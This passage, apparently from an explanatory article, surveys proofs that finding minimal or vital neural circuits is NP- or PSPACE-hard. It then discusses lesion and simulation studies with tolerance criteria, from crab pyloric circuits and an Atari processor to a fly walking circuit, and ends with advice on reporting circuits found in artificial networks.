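Ramaswamy also estimated how many experiments are feasible, assuming one per second over an animal's lifetime. He compared nine species, from a roundworm to the elephant, and found that most have more neurons than they live seconds. A human brain, for example, has about 86 billion neurons, but 80 years contain only 2.5 billion seconds. Even ten experiments per second would not be enough for one per neuron.

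He concludes that for most species of interest, the number of experiments must grow more slowly than the number of neurons. The binary search for a circuit with a known breaking point meets this condition, since it needs about 37 experiments for 100 billion neurons. But the search requires the animal to be in the same state at the start of each experiment, or enough repetitions to average out the differences.

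In June 2020 the journal eLife sent Ramaswamy a decision letter on *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*. The reviewers called the issue extremely important, but their main objection was that the worst case may not be typical. They gave the example of 3SAT, which is NP-complete but hard only for a narrow range of parameters, and added that real brain circuits might be easy even in the worst case. They also warned that "in general" means "in the worst case" to a theorist but "most of the time" to a neuroscientist.

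The reviewers doubted the definition of understanding too. Researchers usually take understanding to mean having a short description of what a circuit computes and how. The reviewers thought we might understand a circuit in that sense without being able to answer any of the six questions. Their example was a synfire chain, in which groups of neurons fire one after another. But Ramaswamy uses the same example to argue that if we know a circuit is a synfire chain, we can immediately name some vital sets, because silencing a whole group breaks the chain.

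### Will the output neuron ever fire?

*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) showed that four of the six questions are PSPACE-hard: the three about sufficient circuits and the one about single vital neurons. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, so they might have no fast algorithm even if P = NP.

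In their model, every neuron is either on (1) or off (0), and time advances in steps. If neuron $v$ receives connections with weights $w_i$ from neurons $u_i$ and has threshold $b$, then

$$v(t+1) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_i w_i u_i(t) \geq b, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Sharma and Srivastava prove that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a neural circuit's output neuron ever fires when only the input neuron is on at the start. The problem is this hard even though it only requires working out what a given circuit does, not searching for anything. It remains PSPACE-complete when no weight or threshold exceeds 2 in absolute value and no neuron has more than six connections.

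The difficulty comes from loops. Two neurons that pass a pulse back and forth are each on at every other step, so either one can be the last digit of a binary counter. If one neuron in such a loop inverts the signal instead of copying it, both change every two steps, which gives the next digit. Each higher digit flips when the digits below it have run through all their combinations, and chains of extra neurons delay the signals so that the digits line up. In the published design, about 1,900 neurons give the circuit 40 digits, enough to count to a trillion.

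The counter lets a small circuit test every assignment of a logical formula in turn. Proving PSPACE-hardness requires a circuit that evaluates a quantified formula, which alternates between "there is" and "for every". For example, suppose $\varphi$ requires that $x_3$ is 1 and that $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. Then the statement "there is an $x_3$ such that for every $x_2$ there is an $x_1$ that makes $\varphi$ true" is true, because we can set $x_3 = 1$ and always choose $x_1$ to be the opposite of $x_2$.

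The counter runs from 000 to 111, with $x_3$ as the first digit and $x_1$ as the last. At 101, $\varphi$ is true with $x_2 = 0$, and a pair of neurons switches on to record this. At 110, $\varphi$ is true with $x_2 = 1$ while the pair is still on, so the output neuron fires.

Now suppose $\varphi$ were true only at 001 and 110. No single value of $x_3$ would then work for both values of $x_2$, so the statement would be false. The memory would switch on at 001, but the circuit clears it when $x_3$ changes from 0 to 1, so at 110 the memory would be off and the output neuron would stay silent.

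A longer formula needs one such memory for each "for every" quantifier. The number of neurons grows only polynomially with the formula's length, but the number of steps grows exponentially. Deciding whether a quantified formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem, so the question about the output neuron is PSPACE-hard.

The problem is also in PSPACE. A circuit of $n$ neurons has only $2^n$ possible states, so after that many steps it must have repeated a state. A computer can simulate it for that long while storing only the current state and a step counter.

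### Why approximately smallest circuits are also hard to find

The results about small circuits follow almost immediately. Sharma and Srivastava define a sufficient circuit as one that contains the input and output neurons and whose output neuron fires at some time if and only if the full circuit's does. If the full circuit's output neuron never fires, the input and output neurons alone are a sufficient circuit, because the output neuron never fires there either. If it does fire, a sufficient circuit must also contain the neuron that feeds it. So the smallest sufficient circuit has two neurons if the formula is false and at least three if it is true.

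A short argument extends this to approximation. Suppose that, for some constant $c$, a fast method always found a sufficient circuit at most $c \log_2 N$ times as large as the smallest one, where $N$ is the number of neurons. We could then apply it to the circuit built from a quantified formula.

If the formula is false, the smallest sufficient circuit has two neurons, so the method returns at most $2c \log N$. A larger answer therefore proves that the formula is true.

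If the answer has at most $2c \log N$ neurons, we can simply simulate it. It has at most

$$2^{2c \log N} = N^{2c}$$

states, so it starts to repeat itself after a polynomial number of steps. Because it is a sufficient circuit, its output neuron fires if and only if the full circuit's does, which settles whether the formula is true.

For example, with $N = 1{,}024$ and $c = 1$, the small circuit has at most 20 neurons and about a million states, compared with $2^{1024}$ states for the full circuit. The method would evaluate any quantified formula quickly, so finding a circuit within this factor of the smallest size is PSPACE-hard. The factor applies only to the circuit's size, and the circuit must still reproduce the behaviour exactly.

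These proofs all use the small circuit to find out whether the full circuit ever produces the behaviour. An experimenter usually knows already that it does, because she has seen the animal perform the behaviour. The proofs by Sharma and Srivastava do not show that the problem is hard when this is known, although a different construction might. Ramaswamy's NP-hardness proofs still apply, because his full circuits always produce the behaviour.

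### Trained networks without endless loops

A feedforward network has no loops, so we can simulate it by computing each neuron once, layer by layer. This takes about as many multiplications as there are weights. Sharma and Srivastava note that the simulation problem is easy for loop-free circuits, so their PSPACE-hardness argument does not apply to feedforward networks.

It also doesn't apply to a recurrent network, which has loops, if we only ask what happens within a stated, modest number of steps. Simulating 1,000 steps takes 1,000 passes through the network. A language model also has a loop when it generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. But if the text has a length limit, we can run the model to the end. Simulation becomes hard when we ask whether something will ever happen or allow an exponential number of steps, as in the earlier results on networks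 that run repeatedly.

Ramaswamy's clique circuit has loops too, but its behaviour ends after two volleys, so we could turn it into a feedforward network with one layer for each volley. Each person would then have two neurons, and we could silence one and keep the other. This was impossible in the original circuit, so the proof would no longer work as it stands. Ramaswamy acknowledged in 2018 that his results "do not directly map to contemporary deep networks", though he speculated that a similar barrier might exist.

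In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) therefore gave new hardness proofs for feedforward ReLU networks that output 0 or 1. Their network for the clique problem has a separate neuron for each edge of the graph instead of the second volley. They have since written that the earlier graph models cannot inform circuit discovery in artificial networks.

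That goes slightly too far, because one of Ramaswamy's constructions has no loops and carries over almost unchanged. This construction concerns minimal vital sets and starts from the hitting set problem, in which we must choose $k$ people so that every committee on a given list contains at least one of them.

In the corresponding network, each person has a neuron that switches on when the input does. Each committee has $k+1$ identical neurons, which switch on only if all its members' neurons are on. For a committee of three, a ReLU computes this as $\text{ReLU}(p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2)$. The output is 1 if any committee neuron is on. To turn the output off by silencing people's neurons, we must silence at least one member of every committee. Silencing a committee's own neurons instead would mean silencing all $k+1$, which is too many.

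For $k \geq 2$, a minimal vital set of exactly $k$ neurons therefore exists if and only if there is a group of $k$ people from which nobody can be dropped. Finding such a group is hard, so finding minimal vital sets of a given size is hard in ReLU networks too.

The lifetime argument doesn't apply to trained networks, because we can copy a network, run the copies in parallel and restart each one from the same state. Even a million experiments per neuron may be feasible for a small network.

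### Full access does not remove the hardness

The new proofs for ReLU networks confirm that full access to a network's weights and neurons does not make its smallest circuits easy to find in the worst case. Ramaswamy had already pointed out that his theorems hold even for someone with an exact simulation of the circuit, which is what the owner of a trained network has. Many researchers had expected trained networks to be much easier to reverse-engineer than brains, because every weight is visible and anyone can switch off any neuron.

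Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, make the same claim about both natural and artificial systems. They report that finding a sufficient circuit stays hard even with a complete wiring map and no limits on observing or perturbing the neurons, and that the task is inapproximable. This is weaker evidence than the published proofs because it comes from a conference abstract that contains no proofs and does not specify what kind of approximation it means.

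### Behaviour that comes in degrees

In all the circuits that Ramaswamy and Sharma and Srivastava construct, the output neuron either fires or stays silent. Such a circuit can't perform at 90 percent, so accepting 90 percent of full performance makes no difference. But real behaviour often gets worse gradually, and the theorems don't show how hard the questions are in that case.

The eLife reviewers suggested that Ramaswamy replace "perform the task" with a required level of performance and test the questions on more realistic networks. They expected the answers to be easy to find for a linear network, whose output is a weighted sum of its neurons' activities.

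That holds if the activities vary independently around zero. Silencing a neuron then adds a fixed amount to the mean squared error, so we can silence the neurons with the smallest contributions first and stop before the error exceeds the limit.

If the neurons respond to the same stimulus, however, their effects can cancel. Suppose each has activity 1 and their weights are 5, −3, 8, −2 and 7. We can silence the neurons with weights 5, −3 and −2 without changing the output, because these weights add up to zero. Finding weights that add up to zero is a version of the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete when the numbers can have many digits. So finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the output exactly can be hard even in a linear network.

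The problem is easier if the output may be off by a small amount, such as 1 percent of the largest weight. We can then round all the weights to multiples of this tolerance divided by the number of neurons. The rounded weights have only a polynomial number of possible sums, so dynamic programming can quickly find a circuit that stays within the tolerance and is no larger than the smallest exact one.

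With many outputs, this no longer works in general. Suppose one neuron subtracts 1 from every output and each of the others adds 1 to three outputs. To silence at least one neuron while keeping every output less than 1 away from its original value, we must silence the subtracting neuron and a set of the others that together add 1 to each output exactly once. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-complete. So the problem is hard even when the tolerance is almost as large as the largest weight.

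The reviewers suspected that the questions would be unanswerable for deep networks even with a performance threshold. In the worst case, finding the smallest sufficient circuit is indeed NP-hard at any positive accuracy threshold, as the friendship network in the previous section shows.

The reviewers also proposed a simplified model in which deleting a neuron always lowers performance, which they thought was close to true of both deep networks and brains. In this model, one pass through the neurons finds a minimal circuit, but finding the smallest one is still NP-hard. In the friendship network, adding a neuron never lowers performance, and we can make every deletion lower it by giving each neuron a bonus too small to make up for a wrong output.

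## Lesion and simulation experiments in which approximate behaviour is enough

Anyone who asks which neurons an animal needs for walking must first decide what counts as walking. This decision does not arise in the hardness proofs because their output neurons either fire or stay silent. Experimenters who work with simulated circuits have to choose a criterion, and their answers depend on it.

### Many settings for one rhythm

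The pyloric circuit is a small group of neurons that moves part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed, repeating order. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of this circuit. Each version had three model cells and seven synapses, with different cell properties and synapse strengths. About 450,000 versions, or roughly 2 percent, produced an acceptable rhythm. Some had almost identical rhythms but very different parameters.

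An acceptable version is therefore easy to find. If 2 percent of versions are acceptable, 150 random picks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. But we can infer little about the parameters from the rhythm they produce.

Circuit parameters can still vary widely under a stricter criterion. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes two collections of model pyloric circuits. Circuits in the first only had to meet general criteria for the rhythm, and they produced eight kinds of rhythm. Circuits in the second also needed burst timing close to measurements from real animals, and they all produced the same kind. Even so, 7 of the 15 parameters in the second collection varied over more than 94 percent of their permitted range.

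*Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many measured parameters also vary two- to sixfold between real animals, which suggests that each animal has its own "good enough" solution. The rhythm survives large changes in temperature or acidity in all of them, but it breaks down under extreme changes, which reveal the hidden differences between animals. Two circuits that match under test conditions may therefore behave differently outside them.

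### The Donkey Kong transistors

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a device that engineers already understand. They used an exact simulation of the 3,510-transistor processor in an early Atari games console. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then tried to start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a game as working if the processor drew its first frame.

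| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so at least one of them is slightly wrong.

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from the table that the processor has some transistors for Donkey Kong and others for Space Invaders. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and any program can use them. If one game needs an operation before its first frame and the other two don't, the transistors for that operation look specific to that game. A fourth game would probably give a different list.

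The criterion can also make a useful transistor look useless, since some of the 1,565 that were harmless to disable may matter only after the first frame. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time, so the result does not show that the processor would work with all 1,565 disabled together. They suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor repeated a single operation, because a failure would then point to that operation.

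### From 4,604 neurons to 148

A fly can walk without its head because the neurons that generate its steps are in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord. Researchers have mapped the cord's neurons and synapses almost completely. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) built a simulation from part of this map and looked for the neurons that produce the walking rhythm.

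The simulation has 4,604 neurons, including 144 motor neurons for the front legs. Each neuron's firing rate moves towards a value set by its weighted input. This value is zero until the input passes a threshold, then rises with the input and levels off. In most runs the neurons stayed on the nearly straight part of this curve, so a ReLU would have given much the same result.

The map shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not each neuron's threshold, gain, maximum rate or reaction time. Pugliese and colleagues drew these 18,416 values at random from plausible ranges and repeated their experiments with many draws.

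They stimulated DNg100, a neuron that descends from the brain and makes headless flies walk when activated. They scored the rhythm of the motor neurons from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly periodic, and counted scores of at least 0.5 as successes.

To find a small circuit, they silenced one randomly chosen interneuron (a neuron that connects other neurons) at a time, favouring less active ones. If the score stayed at 0.5 or above, they removed the neuron permanently. Otherwise they put it back. A run ended when silencing any one of the remaining interneurons would bring the rhythm's score below 0.5.

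Of 1,024 runs, 636 ended with the same three interneurons. Two of these, E1 and E2, are excitatory, and the third, I1, is inhibitory. DNg100 excites E1, E1 excites E2, and E2 excites I1. After a short delay, I1 suppresses E1 and E2, which removes its own input, so it falls silent and the cycle starts again. The circuit has 148 neurons, including DNg100 and the 144 motor neurons, which the procedure never removed.

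In another 102 runs, a different inhibitory neuron, I2, took the place of I1. This fits the full simulation, where silencing E1 or E2 stops the rhythm but silencing I1 does not, because other inhibitory neurons compensate. I1 is therefore essential to the rhythm only in the small circuit.

In the full simulation, stronger stimulation of DNg100 makes the rhythm faster, and Pugliese and colleagues confirmed this in headless flies. In the three-interneuron circuit, stronger stimulation doesn't change the frequency. The score measures only how regular the rhythm is, so the procedure could remove whatever controls its speed without lowering the score.

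### The same circuit with stated tolerances

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, a preprint dated November 2026, tested the 148-neuron circuit again on 32 new draws of the neurons' properties. For each draw, they compared its rhythm score $q$ with that of the full simulation and calculated the degradation:

$$d = \max\{0,\; q_{\text{full}} - q_{\text{circuit}}\}.$$

They tolerate a mean degradation of at most 0.05 and a score below 0.5 on at most 20 percent of draws. The table shows the results for several sets of interneurons, each of which also includes the 145 fixed neurons.

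| Interneurons kept | Mean degradation | Worst draw | Draws below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 1.000 | 32 of 32 |
| Any two of E1, E2 and I1 | 0.912 | 1.000 | 32 of 32 |
| E1, E2 and I1 | 0.017 | 0.332 | 0 of 32 |
| E1, E2, I1 and I2 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0 of 32 |
| E1, E2, I1 and 73 random others | 0.009 to 0.024 | not given | 0 of 32 |
| 76 random ones without E1, E2 or I1 | 0.912 | 1.000 | 32 of 32 |

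Removing any one of the three interneurons does as much damage as removing all three, and the matching neuron from the other side of the body cannot replace any of them. This does not prove that 148 is the smallest possible size, because Mahdavi and colleagues tested only a few of the nearly 15 billion ways to choose three interneurons from the 4,459 candidates.

The circuit meets the tolerance on average but not on every draw. Its degradation totals about 0.54 over 32 draws, a mean of 0.017, but a single draw accounts for 0.33 of that total. The other 31 average less than 0.007. Even on the worst draw, the score stays above 0.5, so the circuit passes the original test of Pugliese and colleagues. But a user who needs every draw to be within 0.05 would reject it. Of the circuits that Mahdavi and colleagues tested, only the one with I2 added meets this stricter requirement, so the answer rises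 from three interneurons to four.

### What 32 draws can certify

Mahdavi and colleagues use a bootstrap to put an upper bound on the mean degradation. They resample the 32 results many times, with replacement, and measure how much the mean varies. The bootstrap reuses only observed results, so it cannot account for a rare draw that is much worse than any of them.

Hoeffding's inequality does account for such draws, since it holds for any distribution of degradations between 0 and 1. At 95 percent confidence, it adds

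$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 32}} \approx 0.216$$

to the observed mean, for an upper bound of about 0.233. This is far above the tolerance of 0.05. Even a circuit with no degradation on any of the 32 draws would miss it. Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their certificates mean only that a circuit passed their stated test.

About 1,360 draws would be enough to bring the Hoeffding bound down to 0.05 if the mean stayed at 0.017. Pugliese and colleagues ran the full simulation 1,024 times in about 18 minutes on four GPUs. At that speed, running the full network and the small circuit 1,360 times each would take less than an hour.

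The evidence on the failure rate is stronger. After 32 draws without a failure, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/32}$, or about 0.089. The preprint gives 0.091, but both numbers are well below the permitted 20 percent. The circuit could still fail on several percent of draws.

### Looser tolerances and other tasks

If the permitted mean degradation rises from 0.05 to 0.10, other circuits qualify. One consists of E1, E2 and I2, the same alternative that Pugliese and colleagues found in 102 runs. Its mean degradation is 0.078, and it fails on one of the 32 draws. Another has four interneurons, none of them I1. Its mean degradation is 0.090 and it fails on no draws, although the preprint gives conflicting sizes for the search run that produced it.

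Whether a circuit of three interneurons needs I1 therefore depends on the tolerance. At 0.05, E1, E2 and I1 are the only set of three interneurons known to pass. At 0.10, E1, E2 and I2 also pass, so two researchers might find different sets and each call theirs "the walking circuit".

Which neurons are needed may also depend on the task. Mahdavi and colleagues ran a new search for the original task, in which the active motor neurons must have an average rhythm score of at least 0.5. They then searched for a circuit that makes at least half as many motor neurons oscillate as the full simulation does. The searches returned ten interneurons for the original task and four for the new one. Only E1, E2 and one other interneuron appear in both sets.

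This comparison is weaker than it looks, because some of the difference between the two sets may come from the search instead of the task. Three interneurons are enough for the original task at the same tolerance, so the search that returned ten missed a smaller solution. Running the circuit of E1, E2 and I1 on the new task would test this directly. The new task is also easy, since about one oscillating motor neuron is enough to pass.

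Pugliese and colleagues offer better evidence, although they changed the stimulus as well as the behaviour. When they stimulated another neuron from the brain, DNb08, headless flies waved their legs as if searching for a foothold. In the simulation, 465 of 1,024 pruning runs for DNb08 ended with the same five interneurons: E1, E2, I2 and two that the walking circuit lacks. Walking and leg-waving seem to share a core of neurons but need different additional ones.

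### Searches that failed or proved little

Mahdavi and colleagues used two search methods, and neither is reliable. The first removes large groups of neurons at once and splits a group whenever its removal destroys the rhythm. In five of seven runs, it reached 148 neurons after 66 to 97 tests. Three of those runs found E1, E2 and I1, and two found E1, E2 and I2. The other two runs got stuck at 319 and 4,046 neurons. The second method tries removals of several sizes and keeps the most promising results. It stopped at 221 neurons after 400 tests, and 73 of those neurons were unnecessary.

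In a different simulation of the nerve cord, with 2,488 neurons, the search did no better than random removal. Removing 276 neurons chosen by the search caused a degradation of 0.490, compared with 0.502 for 276 chosen at random. This is probably because the model treated every neuron as excitatory. When Mahdavi and colleagues added inhibition, the search could remove all 2,416 candidates, but only because the fixed input and output neurons alone reproduced 95 percent of the response. Without that baseline, the result would have looked like a large reduction.

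They also simulated the fly's entire central nervous system, which has 176,422 neurons. The 18,752 fixed neurons alone fail on every draw, with a degradation of 0.746. Adding 93 neurons found by the search lowers it to 0.462. Random sets of 788 neurons never got below 0.621, so the choice of neurons matters. But 0.462 passes only because the tolerance in this case was 0.5, and a circuit that loses almost half of the response is a very loose approximation. At a strict tolerance, the search removed 62,844 neurons with a degradation of 0.007, while removing the same number at random degraded the response by 0.727 on average.

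### From the simulator to the fly

Mahdavi and colleagues warn that every number in their preprint describes a simulator, not an animal. They also call their test of the walking circuit circular, because Pugliese and colleagues found the circuit with the same simulator and the same score. The test shows that the circuit still works when the neurons' properties are resampled, but it will not reveal errors in how the simulator represents the fly.

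A simulation based on a wiring map relies on several assumptions. *Connectomes* (2026), a review, points out that researchers use a connection's predicted chemical type to infer whether it excites or inhibits, and its number of synapses to estimate its strength. Errors in either carry over into the simulated activity. The walking simulation also fails to coordinate the left and right legs, and some muscles that a walking fly probably uses stay inactive or lack a rhythm.

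Salil Bidaye and colleagues instead looked for the walking circuit by tracing connections from neurons known to start, stop or reverse walking. According to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026), they identified five neurons, only one of which belongs to the three-interneuron circuit. Their method may also have missed some neurons, because it considered only direct connections. The decisive experiment would be to silence E1 or E2 in a living fly and see whether DNg100 can still make it walk. Pugliese and colleagues say this requires new genetic tools that target those neurons.

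### Reporting circuits in artificial networks

Researchers can test a trained network directly, without a simulator, so they can randomly sample inputs instead of guesses about the neurons. Testing thousands of samples often takes little compute, and with that many, researchers can get a bound that holds for any distribution.

The other difficulties remain even when approximate behaviour is enough. Mahdavi and colleagues note that researchers looking for circuits in artificial networks face the same problem that some parts seem unimportant individually but are necessary together. A circuit can also perform well enough on average but badly on a few inputs, or be one of several that work equally well.

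Suppose a researcher reports that a circuit of 40 neurons in an image classifier is enough to recognise dogs. To judge this claim, a reader needs to know how much accuracy the circuit was allowed to lose, whether that limit applies to the average or to every breed, and which photographs the researcher used. The final test should use photographs that played no part in the search. The report should also give the network's accuracy with all the candidate neurons switched off, because if it is still high, finding 40 that are enough shows little. The researcher should also repeat the search from different starting points and publish every circuit that passes. If ten searches return ten circuits and only five neurons appear in all ten, those five are the best candidates for further study, and the other 35 in any one circuit may be replaceable.
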